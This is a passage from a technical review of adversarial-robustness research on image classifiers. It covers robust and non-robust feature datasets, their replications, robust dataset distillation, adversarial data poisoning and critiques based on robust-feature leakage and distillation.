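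The two studies probably differ in more than augmentation. Without it, Li and colleagues still measured 8.24%, more than the earlier study found for any of its four networks. Those four networks trained for up to 2,000 passes over the data, compared with 50 in Li and colleagues' study, and long training tends to make networks more confident. Tsilivis and colleagues also chose the learning rate that gave the best robust accuracy under gradient attacks, which could favour networks whose gradients mislead the attack.

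PGD still overstated robustness slightly in the experiments by Li and colleagues. In one ℓ∞ comparison, accuracy was 14.35% under 1,000 steps of PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues concluded that the data are not the only source of adversarial vulnerability, and that robust models need training that also addresses weaknesses in the model. They supported this with poor results from training on D_R with other learning methods. But such results are evidence of weaknesses in the model only if every feature in D_R is robust.

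### The 2026 replication

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the whole experiment with ℓ∞ attacks. They trained the robust reference model, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 against attacks of 8/255. They measured robustness with 100-step PGD attacks, each targeting a chosen wrong class.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
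|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Standard, D_R | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Standard, D_NR | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

As in 2019, both matched datasets gave good clean accuracy, and only D_R gave more than trivial robustness. But at 8/255, the perturbation budget used to train the reference model, robust accuracy was 61.6% for adversarial training and only 2.0% for D_R. Even these figures may overstate robustness, since the attack had to produce one particular class, which is usually harder than producing any wrong class.

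This test uses a much larger budget than the 2019 tests did. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues allowed. The near-zero score at 8/255 is therefore compatible with 21.85% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

Measuring accuracy at a single budget can also make the effect of D_R look larger or smaller than it is. Crawford and colleagues tested some models at other budgets, and interpolating between their results gives a rough comparison. Accuracy falls to 42% at a budget of about 1.8/255 after standard training, 3/255 after training on D_R, and 11/255 after adversarial training. By this measure, models trained on D_R withstand changes about 1.7 times as large as models with standard training do, and adversarially trained models withstand changes about six times as large.

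Results on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, were similar but less extreme. At 8/255, the standard model scored 4.0%, the D_R model 12.7% and the adversarially trained model 63.2%.

### Matching images to the D_R-trained model

To find out what the D_R-trained model had learned, Crawford and colleagues then used it as a new reference model and built a second-order robust dataset by matching images to its representation. If the model had learned the same robust features as the original reference model, the new images should have resembled their targets, as the images in D_R do.

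Images optimised to match a target's representation in the D_R-trained model looked much more like their start images, as the images in D_NR do. The optimisation could match the representation of a target from another class without replacing the visible object. Crawford and colleagues concluded that the model relied on non-robust features, even though its training images were supposed to lack them.

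They judged this by looking at example images. The result is also not fully independent of the low robust accuracy, since a model that small changes can fool is likely to have a representation that small changes can shift. Still, it shows a weakness in the representation, which makes it less likely that the final linear classifier alone causes the low robust accuracy.

Crawford and colleagues had first suspected a different cause, namely that training on D_R might leave a model with flaws specific to its own weights, which adversarial training would remove. But most successful attacks on such a model at 8/255 also shifted the outputs of other models trained in the same way. The team took this as a sign that the attacks had changed predictive features of the data.

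### How robust patterns can contain fragile ones

Non-robust features could return in this way if they are parts of robust ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, called this relationship entanglement. For example, a robust feature might respond to the whole shape of a dog, and a non-robust feature only to the texture of its nose. The nose texture predicts "dog" because it is part of a dog, but a small change to the pixels can erase or imitate it. Other non-robust features might respond to quirks of the dataset unrelated to the visible object.

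An example shows why such features are difficult to remove. Suppose a pattern covers 100 pixels, each with the value 0.1y, where the label y is +1 or −1. One classifier uses the sum of the pixels and another uses only the first pixel. Both are always right on unaltered inputs. An attacker can change the input by up to 0.5 in ℓ2 norm.

| | Sum of 100 pixels | First pixel only |
|---|---|---|
| Value when y = +1 | 10 | 0.1 |
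| Largest reduction by the attacker | 5 | 0.5 |
| Value after the attack | 5 | −0.4 |

The attacker can change the sum by at most 0.5 × √100 = 5, so its sign stays correct. The same budget is enough to reverse the first pixel. The sum is therefore a robust feature and the pixel is a non-robust one, even though both measure the same pattern. A dataset that contains the whole pattern must also contain the first pixel.

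Which feature a model learns then depends on how it is trained. In this example, a linear model trained by gradient descent from zero would give every pixel the same weight and so learn the robust sum. Deep networks are not guaranteed to do the same. Springer and colleagues suggested that networks may tend to learn simple functions, and that once an easily learned feature has reduced the loss, little gradient remains for learning others. If fragile parts of a pattern are easier to learn than the whole, learning them may stop the network from learning the whole pattern.

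Springer and colleagues tested for entanglement by training networks on non-robust features and testing them on images designed to contain only robust ones. They trained the networks on versions of D_rand and D_det, in which small adversarial changes push each image towards a new class, which becomes its label. The new class is random in D_rand and follows a fixed rule in D_det. They made the test images as in D_R, by matching CIFAR-10 test images to the representations of networks adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets from 1/16 to 1.

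Networks trained on D_rand classified 21% to 23% of these test images correctly, about twice the 10% expected from guessing. But a little information about the visible objects might have leaked into the labels of D_rand. D_det controls for this because the visible object in each training image never belongs to the labeled class, so a network that learned from visible objects should score below chance on the test images. The D_det network instead scored 11.1% to 14.3%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images, it scored 21.8% to 24.4%, where chance is 11.1%.

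The ImageNet result is strong evidence of some overlap, while the CIFAR-10 result is only slightly above chance. Both results could also arise because feature matching only approximately removes non-robust features, so the test images may have kept some that are unrelated to the visible object. Under either explanation, images built like those in D_R contain patterns that a network trained on non-robust features can use.

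A standard network trained on the original CIFAR-10 images also classified these images well, with 79.9% accuracy on those matched to the least robust of these reference models and 69.2% on those matched to a model trained with a budget of 0.5. This fits the idea that standard and robust networks respond to overlapping patterns, even though they measure them differently.

Crawford and colleagues attributed the robustness gap to entanglement. They argued that a model's features depend on how the model processes the images as well as on the dataset. If the robust patterns in D_R include useful fragile parts, standard training can still produce a model that relies on those parts.

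### Attempts to build better robust datasets

Some researchers have tried to optimise robustness directly instead of selecting features. Tsilivis and colleagues did this with kernel regression, a method that predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. Its prediction has an explicit formula:

f(x) = K(x, X)ᵀ · K(X, X)⁻¹ · Y

where X contains the training images, Y contains their labels and K measures similarity. They chose a K that describes the training of infinitely wide neural networks. Because the formula contains the training images, gradient descent can adjust their pixels to reduce the error on attacked images, without retraining a network at every step.

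The resulting dataset, adv-KIP, had the same weakness as D_R, but to a greater degree. A simple convolutional network trained on the CIFAR-10 version scored 67.0% under PGD at 8/255, more than twice the 31.5% that adversarial training gave the same network. Under AutoAttack it scored 0.0%, compared with 26.2% for adversarial training. Its accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 passes over the data, when the training loss had already reached zero. The optimisation measured robustness with gradient attacks, and it produced images that taught networks to resist those attacks without becoming robust.

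More recent work combines this aim with dataset distillation. Compression alone does not reliably make models robust. When Tsilivis and colleagues distilled CIFAR-10 to 5,000 images without considering attacks, kernel regression on those images scored 52.5% on clean images and 0.2% against a single-step attack. However, the survey *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025) describes a benchmark, DD-RobustBench, in which models trained on very small distilled datasets could be more robust than models trained on the original data. This advantage shrank as the number of images per class grew. One possible reason is that a few images can convey only coarse patterns, but the benchmark does not establish this.

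Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, adapted the trajectory-matching method of Cazenavette and colleagues to adversarial training. They recorded a network's weights during adversarial training on the full dataset, then adjusted the synthetic images so that standard training on them would follow the same path. From a recorded point t, the method minimises

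‖θ_synthetic(t + N) − θ_recorded(t + M)‖² / ‖θ_recorded(t + M) − θ_recorded(t)‖²

where N is the number of training steps on the synthetic images and M is the number of steps along the recorded path. The denominator adjusts for how far the recorded weights moved.

Simply replacing standard training with adversarial training in this method lowered clean accuracy and did not improve robustness. Lai and colleagues found that weights change more abruptly during adversarial training, which makes the path hard to reproduce with a few images. They therefore smoothed the path by replacing the weights at each step with a running average:

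θ_average(t) = α · θ_average(t − 1) + (1 − α) · θ(t)

With smoothing, standard training on 10 or 50 images per class gave more robust models than earlier distillation methods. But the main comparison used only ten steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Results from adv-KIP showed that a model can do well on such a test and still fail completely under AutoAttack. Lai and colleagues made a similar criticism of GUARD, an earlier method that tries to reduce the curvature of the loss around each image, noting that its developers had tested it only against relatively weak attacks.

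Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, focused on the images that are easiest to attack. They defined the robust margin of an image as

m(x) = min over allowed δ of [ z_y(x + δ) − max over k ≠ y of z_k(x + δ) ]

An image's margin is the lead that the correct class keeps after the worst allowed change to the image, and the model resists every allowed attack on that image only if the margin is positive. Earlier methods such as ROME moved the average representation of attacked images in each class towards the average for clean ones. An average can look good even if many individual images have negative margins. The new method, C²R, ranks synthetic images by their estimated margins and works on the smallest first. It also pulls each image's representation towards those of its attacked version and other images in its class, and pushes it away from those of images in other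 classes.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and several larger datasets with six kinds of attack, C²R improved robust accuracy by an average of 2.8% over earlier robust distillation methods. This suggests that the choice of images can still make standard training more robust. The images may also contain non-robust features, because the method optimises the trained model's behaviour without restricting which features the images contain.

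### Weakness in the model or failure to isolate features?

The shortfall of D_R has two main explanations. Li and colleagues argue that robust features are not enough, because standard training leaves weaknesses in the model that data alone cannot fix. Crawford and colleagues argue that feature matching never isolated the robust features, so the model trained on D_R went back to using fragile ones.

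The results for the D_R-trained model suggest that the construction of D_R failed to isolate robust features. If the model had learned only robust features and was vulnerable because of some unrelated flaw, images matched to its representation should still have looked like their targets, but they did not. Attacks on it should also have relied mostly on flaws specific to that model, but at 8/255 few did. Some fragile features could also be expected to remain, because the reference model was only partly robust and the construction did not directly control features outside that model's representation.

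The evidence is less clear for smaller attacks. At 3/255, the D_R model still classified 42.2% of attacked images correctly, and about 40% of the successful attacks barely affected Crawford and colleagues' comparison models. So some of the gap at that attack size could come from flaws in individual models.

Entanglement also links the two explanations, because the failure to isolate robust features could be due to a limit of the data even though the remedy has to come from the training method. If every robust pattern has predictive but fragile parts, no choice of images can remove all the non-robust features and keep the robust ones. The training method must then make the model use the whole pattern, as adversarial training does by penalising reliance on any part that the attacker can change.

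These results don't overturn the narrower claim that Ilyas and colleagues made from D_R, that vulnerability depends on the dataset as well as the training method. Changing only the images produced a modest gain in robustness, and with data augmentation a gain of similar size survived AutoAttack. The stronger claim, that vulnerability would disappear if a dataset contained only robust features, remains untested because D_R is not such a dataset. If standard training on some dataset produced models as robust under AutoAttack as adversarially trained ones, that would show that changing the data can fix every weakness in the model.

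## Can a model learn from non-robust features alone?

Models trained on D_NR, the matched non-robust dataset, reach good accuracy, but this does not show that a model can learn from non-robust features alone, because D_NR may also contain robust features. Ilyas and colleagues therefore built two more datasets, D_rand and D_det, by changing each image so little that its robust features should survive. Any useful signal the change adds should then be non-robust.

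### Building D_rand and D_det

Each new image starts as a training image x with label y. The builder chooses a target class t and looks for the image x′ that minimises

L(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε

where L is the loss of a standardly trained reference model. The result enters the new dataset with the label t. This is an ordinary targeted attack, except that the attacked images become training data. Feature matching copies the representation of one particular image, whereas this method only has to make the reference model answer t.

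Ilyas and colleagues changed each CIFAR-10 image with 100 PGD steps of ℓ2 length 0.1, limiting the total ℓ2 change to 0.5. For Restricted ImageNet, they used the same steps and a limit of 3. People can hardly tell the new images from the originals, so the new labels look wrong.

The two datasets differ in how the builder chooses t. In D_rand, t is random, so about one image in ten keeps its correct label. In D_det, t is y + 1, and the last class wraps round to the first. Every cat gets the label "deer", the next class in CIFAR-10's order, and every truck gets the label "airplane".

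With two classes, the aim is for features to relate to the new labels as follows.

| Average of t · f(x′) | D_rand | D_det |
|---|---|---|
| f is useful and non-robust | above 0 | above 0 |
| f is robust | about 0 | below 0 |

The second row follows from the definition of a robust feature, since no attack within the budget can destroy its average agreement with the original label y. In D_rand, t is random, so a feature that agrees with y gives no information about t. In D_det, such a feature is misleading, because images that look like cats are always labeled "deer".

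The first row is less certain. The reference model now classifies the image as t although the robust features still indicate y, so something fragile in the image must indicate t. The experiment tests whether this also predicts the class of ordinary photographs.

The argument for D_rand has a gap. By definition, an attack cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can still shift the feature slightly towards t, and a model might learn from many such shifts. D_det controls for this effect.

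### The two-feature example

In the earlier example, a standard reference model uses both the robust coordinate x1 and the fragile coordinate x2, which always equals 0.1y. An attack towards t therefore adds 0.2t, the full budget, to each coordinate.

The attack changes an input (1, 0.1) with label +1 and target −1 to (0.8, −0.1). The robust coordinate still clearly indicates +1, but the fragile one now indicates −1, matching the new label. In D_det, where t is always −y, this happens to every input. In D_rand, it happens to half of them, and the other half move further in the direction of their original label.

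| | Original data | D_rand | D_det |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of f1 = x1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Usefulness of f2 = 10·x2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

These figures keep the scaling from the original data, so one of them can exceed 1. The leak is the 0.2 for f1 in D_rand, which was zero before the attack.

With the simple training loss, which weights features by their usefulness, a model trained on D_det computes −0.6·x1 + 10·x2. On ordinary inputs, the second term equals y and the first is at most 0.6 in size, so the model classifies them all correctly, even though it has learned the wrong sign for the robust feature. The model trained on D_rand also classifies them all correctly. Models trained on real datasets may be less accurate, because the fragile features in those datasets may predict less well than the robust ones.

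### Accuracy on ordinary photographs

Ilyas and colleagues used standard training to build new models from both datasets and tested them on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in 2026.

| Training set | CIFAR-10, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 2026 | Restricted ImageNet, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| D_rand | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
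| D_det | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

All four CIFAR-10 results for D_rand and D_det are far above chance. The replication's result was close to the original for D_rand but ten points lower for D_det. In D_det, a model can learn the labels from either the visible objects or the perturbations, and how much it relies on each may depend on details of the attack and the training.

The Restricted ImageNet scores depend heavily on the dog class. It covers 118 of the 203 original classes, so if each contributes the same number of test images, a model that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. A model would not learn to do that from D_det, because the rule gives all the dog photographs another label. Still, the 64.4% score could come mostly from this one class, so the CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret.

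Tuning could also inflate the scores. Images held out from D_rand or D_det carry the altered labels, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary photographs, and a researcher might choose training settings by their results on the ordinary test set instead. To guard against this, Ilyas and colleagues also tested the models on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that Recht and colleagues had collected. The D_rand model scored 55% and the D_det model 44%. Most models lose a predictable amount of accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, and these two did better than that pattern would predict.

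The results count against explaining adversarial examples purely by overfitting. If the attack had exploited only quirks of the training images, learning those quirks would not have made a model more accurate on new photographs. The results also help with a problem in the definitions, which allow a contrived non-robust feature made by adding a useless fragile signal to a useful robust one. An attack could reverse such a feature by changing only its useless part. But a model that learned the useless part would not classify ordinary photographs accurately, so the fragile signals in D_det must include some that are useful by themselves.

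### What the model learns when two signals compete

Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt both datasets using an adversarially trained reference model. Small perturbations rarely change this model's predictions, so they should carry little information about the target label t. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 63.3% to 25.2% for D_rand and from 43.7% to 5.8% for D_det. The labelling rules and attack procedure were unchanged, so the earlier accuracy must depend on what a standard model's perturbations contain.

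The D_rand figure is still above chance, so even the robust model's perturbations carried some information about t. Test accuracy on both these datasets also declined during training, and the reported figures were measured at the end.

The 5.8% accuracy is below chance, as expected if the model had learned to recognize the visible object and output the next class. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled the ordinary test set by the D_det rule, so that the correct label for a cat became "deer". The model trained on the robust-reference D_det scored 65.5% on this test, and the one trained on the standard-reference D_det scored 16.2%.

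The two-feature example shows the same contrast. A robust reference model uses only x1, so an attack on it does not change x2. In the resulting D_det, both features indicate the wrong class, with usefulness −0.6 and −1.0. A model trained on D_det would classify every relabelled input correctly but no ordinary ones.

The new model trained on the standard-reference D_det relied mainly on fragile features. During training, the visible object and the perturbation both predicted the label, so a model could fit the data with either. On unaltered test photographs, a model that had learned the fragile features of each class would give the correct label, and one that had learned the visible features would give the shifted label. The new model gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2%. The visible objects had some influence too, since the other eight classes each received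 only about 5% of the answers.

This preference is not universal. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) rebuilt D_det with ResNet-18 networks, larger budgets and only ten PGD steps.

| Reference model and attack | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ2 budget 0.5, 100 steps (Ilyas and colleagues) | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Standard, ℓ2 budget 2.5, 10 steps (Nakkiran) | 33.2% | 27.3% |
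| Standard, ℓ∞ budget 8/255, 10 steps (Nakkiran) | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Robust, ℓ2 budget 0.5, 100 steps (Ilyas and colleagues) | 5.8% | 65.5% |

With the ℓ∞ attack, the new model followed the visible objects more often than the fragile features. Nakkiran suggested that PGD might merely leak some features of the target class into the image. Ilyas and colleagues replied that a small leak would have left the model relying mostly on the visible objects, whereas their model relied mostly on the perturbations. That reply holds for their attack but not for the ℓ∞ one. In all three standard-reference experiments, the correct label came up far more often than any of the eight classes that neither signal supports. A model can learn fragile features through standard training even when visible features would also fit the training data, but it does not always rely on the fragile ones most.

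### Transfer between architectures

Ilyas and colleagues used five architectures to test whether adversarial examples transfer because networks learn similar fragile features. They trained each architecture on a D_det built with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary photographs, which indicates how readily it learns the features that the ResNet-50's attacks exploit. They then trained each architecture on the original images and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. The architectures that learned more from D_det were also fooled more often. The pattern held when an attack counted as successful only if the network gave the intended wrong label.

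Five points can't show much by themselves. Five unrelated pairs of numbers would fall into perfect rank order once in 120 tries, and a correlation between them has to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% significance test. Similarity to a ResNet-50 is also a plausible confounder, since an architecture that processes images in much the same way might do well on both measures. This would still involve shared features, but they might be features that one family of architectures tends to learn and other networks don't use.

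Changing the attack while keeping the architecture fixed avoids this problem. Nakkiran's ℓ2 attack made a freshly trained ResNet-18 give the intended label 82.5% of the time, and training on the D_det built with it gave 33.2% accuracy. His ℓ∞ attack transferred 52.1% of the time, and training on its D_det gave 23.7%. When Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the datasets with attacks designed not to transfer, accuracy fell from 62.0% to 11.3% for D_rand and from 33.4% to 7.8% for D_det. Together with the results from the five architectures, these results are good evidence that perturbations transfer when they contain features that other networks can learn from the data.

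### Correct labels, wrong predictions

Nakkiran pointed out a surprising consequence of the D_det result. If someone restores the true labels of the perturbed images in D_det, a model trained on them will often be wrong in a predictable way, even though every training image looks normal and has the right label.

The proof only renames the classes. X(y → y+1) denotes an image of class y that an attack has pushed towards class y+1.

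1. A model trained on X(y → y+1) with the label y + 1 tends to answer y on an ordinary image of class y. This is the D_det result.
2. Subtract 1 from every label in the training set. Training treats class names as arbitrary, so the model's answers also shift down by 1.
3. A model trained on X(y → y+1) with the true label y therefore tends to answer y − 1 on an ordinary image of class y.

With the 2019 figures, such a model would make one particular error for each class, such as calling cats birds and dogs deer, 43.7% of the time. The same renaming applies to the relabelled test, so the model would be right only 16.2% of the time. In the two-feature example, it would learn the weights 0.6 and −1.0 and misclassify every ordinary input.

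The model learns to associate the fragile features of deer with the label "cat", because those features appear only in training images of cats. It then labels an ordinary deer "cat" because the deer has the same features. The corollary restates the D_det result, so it adds no independent evidence, but it predicts which errors a model will make, and other researchers have tested it.

### Evidence from poisoned training data

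Data poisoning means altering training data so that models trained on it fail. Some researchers study it as a way to protect personal photographs, since an owner could publish images that look normal but are useless for training. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) used the corollary's setup in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They attacked every CIFAR-10 training image with 250 PGD steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, kept the true labels, and trained new ResNet-18 networks on the altered images.

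| Training images | Labels | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | True | 94.56% |
| With random noise | True | 90.52% |
| Attacked, standard reference model | True | 6.25% |
| Attacked, standard reference model | Reference model's answers | 78.98% |
| Attacked, robust reference model | True | 81.79% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 reference model's answers | 30.19% |

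A model trained on attacked images with their true labels scored below chance. When the same images carried the reference model's labels instead, accuracy rose to 78.98%. The images must therefore contain much that is useful for classifying photographs, but in the first case it was paired with the wrong labels. A robust reference model produced weak poisons, which fits the earlier control. Training on images of house numbers with the reference model's labels tested whether those labels alone could teach the task. Accuracy was much lower, at 30.19%, but still well above chance, so labels on unrelated images do carry some information.

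The number of attack steps also mattered. With 50 steps instead of 250, the poisoned network kept an accuracy of 16.53%. This may help explain why Nakkiran's ten-step attacks produced a weaker preference for fragile features.

A drop in accuracy does not by itself show that a model has learned features of another class. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) compared several kinds of poison at the same ℓ∞ budget in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. Pushing each class towards a fixed wrong class reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.62% to 15.70%. Adding the same random pattern to every image in a class, with one pattern per class, reduced it to 10.12%, although a random pattern contains nothing about any real class. The network apparently learned to recognise the patterns instead of features of the photographs.

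Adversarial training on the images pushed towards a wrong class brought accuracy back to 84.18%. This is consistent with the model relying on non-robust features, but it doesn't show that they caused the earlier drop, because Tao and colleagues also proved that adversarial training protects against any perturbation within its budget.

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed that the perturbations in poisoned images generally act as shortcuts, easy signals that a network learns before anything difficult. They subtracted the original images from poisoned ones and found that a linear classifier could assign the remaining perturbations to their labels almost perfectly. Its accuracy was 100% for attacks aimed at a fixed wrong class, compared with 49.9% on ordinary images. Simple artificial noise that a linear classifier could also separate by label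 worked as well as the deliberately designed poisons.

Later work mostly follows this account. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) calls it the predominant explanation, and *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes existing methods as adding shortcut features that take precedence over the content of the image. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) made perturbations using only a linear model and reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 12.77%. They also found that networks trained on various existing poisons behave more like linear models. But a poison can work without adding an easy signal. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) identified an effective poison whose perturbations a linear classifier could fit with only 39.58% accuracy, lower than its accuracy in fitting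 ordinary images.

The shortcut account explains why a network learns the perturbation when a visible object is also available. This probably applies to D_det, whose perturbations also push each class towards a fixed wrong one. It does not explain why the network can then classify photographs that contain no perturbations, which is the question the non-robust feature account addresses. A random pattern would be just as easy to learn, but learning it would not help the network classify ordinary photographs of cats, because they do not contain that pattern.

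In a version of the poisoning experiment that pushed all the images of each class towards one other class, Fowl and colleagues found that the network's mistakes matched the class pairs used in the attack. For example, a network trained on dog images pushed towards "cat" classified ordinary cats as dogs. The corollary predicts this particular mistake, but the other account, that the network learned a meaningless shortcut, doesn't explain it.

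Sandoval-Segura and colleagues examined the representations of networks trained on the poisons of Fowl and colleagues. They kept every layer except the last and fitted a new linear classifier on 5,000 unaltered images. Accuracy reached 69.99%, compared with 35.97% for a network with random weights. Networks trained on class-wise random patterns reached 66.79%, but only early in training, after which the useful features deteriorated. With the adversarial poisons, the features kept improving throughout training. Since the poisoned images had their true labels, the networks may have learned some of these features from the visible objects.

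In another experiment, Fowl and colleagues perturbed the images in each CIFAR-10 class towards the class three places later and labelled them as that class, so the label "cat" appeared only on pictures of airplanes. They then deleted every photograph of a cat. The network trained on the remaining images still recognised ordinary cats.

The attack had pushed only cats towards "frog", so deleting the cats also removed every image labelled "frog". The network failed to recognise ordinary frogs and tended to call them trucks, because its training photographs of frogs were labelled "truck". Without images that paired non-robust frog features with the label "frog", it classified frogs by their visible appearance.

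## Could the new models be learning something other than non-robust features?

Two explanations other than non-robust features could account for the accuracy of models trained on D_rand and D_det. The attack may add faint traces of robust, visible features, which the new models then learn. Or, because the labels come from a trained network, the new models may only be learning to imitate that network. Researchers raised both explanations in 2019, in published comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, and the original team replied to each.

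### Leakage of robust features

An attack can shift robust features slightly towards the new label, an effect called robust-feature leakage. In the two-feature example, leakage gives the robust coordinate x1 an average agreement with the new label of 0.2 in D_rand, but the average remains negative in D_det, at −0.6.

A small leak can have a large effect on accuracy. A linear classifier that uses only x1 has to learn only the sign of its weight. After training on D_rand, the weight would be positive and the classifier would get 90% of ordinary inputs right, the same as if it had trained on the original data. After training on D_det, the weight would be negative and it would get only 10% right. In real images, though, a faint signal competes with stronger ones, so a network may never learn it.

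### Goh's test with ten robust features

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much real perturbations leak. The test used the ten features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, one for each class. Each feature is a weighted sum of the pixels, f(x) = w·x, and the effect of the worst change to such a sum has an exact formula:

min over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of y · w·(x + δ) = y · w·x − ε‖w‖₂

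Goh could therefore prove that the features were robust, without relying on an attack that might miss a harmful change. Each feature's average agreement with at least one class stayed at or above zero under any ℓ2 change of up to 0.25. The linear classifier also gave the same answer on at least 80% of test images under any such change.

Goh then trained a new linear classifier on only these ten features and tested it on ordinary photographs. Its accuracy was 23.5% after training on D_rand and 6.81% after training on D_det, compared with 10% for guessing. So the perturbations in D_rand do leak robust features that point to the right class, while the same features in D_det point to the wrong one.

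The proof covers changes of up to 0.25, but Ilyas and colleagues built both datasets with changes of up to 0.5, so some of the ten features might not be robust to the larger changes. The D_det result suggests this matters little, since a score below chance means the features still mostly indicated the original class after the attack.

Goh compared the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88% for a network trained on D_rand, and the 6.81% with 44% for D_det. The latest version of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues gives 63.3% and 43.7% for CIFAR-10, so only the second comparison is right. The 88% matches their D_rand result for Restricted ImageNet, 87.9%, in the next column of the same table. The leak looks more important with the correct figure. The ten features reach 13.5 points above chance, about 25% of the network's 53.3 points above chance. With 88%, the share would have been 17%.

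These shares are only a rough guide. Goh described 23.5% as a weak lower bound, because ten weighted sums of pixels capture little of what is visible in a photograph, and robust features from a deep network might give a higher figure. The test also measures what a classifier can learn from robust features alone, so it does not show that a network with access to every pattern in the images relied on the leaked robust features.

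### Why D_det answers most of the worry

By design, every robust feature in D_det indicates the wrong label on average, including those that Goh did not test. A model that learned robust features from D_det would therefore do badly on ordinary photographs. In their reply to Goh, Engstrom and colleagues said this was one of their main reasons for building D_det. They agreed that an attack can write robust features into D_rand, but did not agree that this affected their main claim. Goh reached much the same view, and considered it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy of models trained on D_det.

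Accuracy is about 20 points lower for D_det than for D_rand, but this gap does not measure the leak. D_det also contains robust features that mislead the model, which would lower its accuracy even if nothing had leaked into D_rand.

D_det leaves two smaller gaps. First, robustness depends on the perturbation budget, so a faint cue that a person could see still counts as non-robust if a change of 0.5 can reverse it. Second, the guarantee covers only the average value of each feature. A deep network could in principle respond to the small shift towards t separately from the feature's overall level, though it would have to ignore a much easier signal.

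### The same test with deep features

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) repeated Goh's test with features from deep networks. It studied universal perturbations, which are single patterns that each push many images towards one class. When magnified, these patterns contain patches that look like the target class, such as the head of a bird or a dog, so they seem especially likely to leak visible features.

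Park and colleagues perturbed images from ImageNet-M10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and labeled each with a random target class, as in D_rand. They trained one network from scratch on these images. For other networks, already trained on the original images, they kept the representation layers and fitted only a new linear classifier.

| Trained on universally perturbed images | Accuracy on ordinary images |
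|---|---|
| Whole network, from scratch | 26.5% |
| Linear classifier on a standard network's features | 36.9% |
| Same, standard network with different initial weights | 35.0% |
| Same, standard network with another architecture (VGG16) | 26.4% |
| Same, robust network | 22.3% |
| Whole network, from scratch, labels shifted by a fixed rule as in D_det | 19.1% |

Robust features alone gave 22.3% accuracy, about three quarters of the above-chance accuracy of the network trained from scratch. The leak could therefore be large for this kind of perturbation. However, features from a separately initialised standard network gave 35.0%, and the procedure differed only in the kind of network that supplied the features. The shifted labels are the better control, because robust features then favour the wrong class, and accuracy was still nine points above chance.

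Park and colleagues also multiplied a universal perturbation by larger and larger factors. If the perturbation worked mainly through robust features, a robust network's predictions should eventually have changed. The standard network responded more and more often, but the robust one did not respond at any scale they tried.

Ordinary perturbations with the same budget carry much more information than universal ones. A network trained on a D_rand built from ordinary perturbations scored 78.7% on ImageNet-M10. A leak of the size found for universal perturbations would explain only a small part of that score, but Park and colleagues did not run the deep-feature test on ordinary perturbations.

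Ilyas and colleagues' control gives a similar estimate of leakage for CIFAR-10. When they built D_rand by attacking a robust network, new models trained on it reached 25.2% accuracy, close to Goh's 23.5%. Such an attack changes the features that a robust network uses, so it should leak more of them than an attack on a standard network does. Leakage therefore does occur, but it probably accounts for only a small part of the 63.3% from D_rand, and it cannot explain the 43.7% from D_det.

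### Learning from a model's mistakes

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argued that D_rand and D_det are special cases of model distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce an old one's outputs. Each attacked image is labeled with the reference model's prediction for it, so the labels carry information about that model. If this is enough to explain the results, the perturbations themselves may not matter.

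To test this, Wallace made a mislabelled dataset without changing any images. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes over the data, which gave 63.1% test accuracy. He then labelled all 50,000 training images with this weak model's predictions and discarded every image it had classified correctly. This left 18,768 photographs, all with wrong labels. A freshly initialised ResNet-18 trained on them for 50 passes classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly, more than the 43.7% from training on D_det.

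In another experiment, Wallace trained a small convolutional network to recognise MNIST digits, with 99.1% accuracy, and ran it on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The digit classifier can only output digits, so it labels a dress "8", for example. A new network trained only on clothing with these labels scored 91.04% on real digits. When Wallace rescaled the clothing images to have the same average brightness and contrast as MNIST, the score rose to 94.5%.

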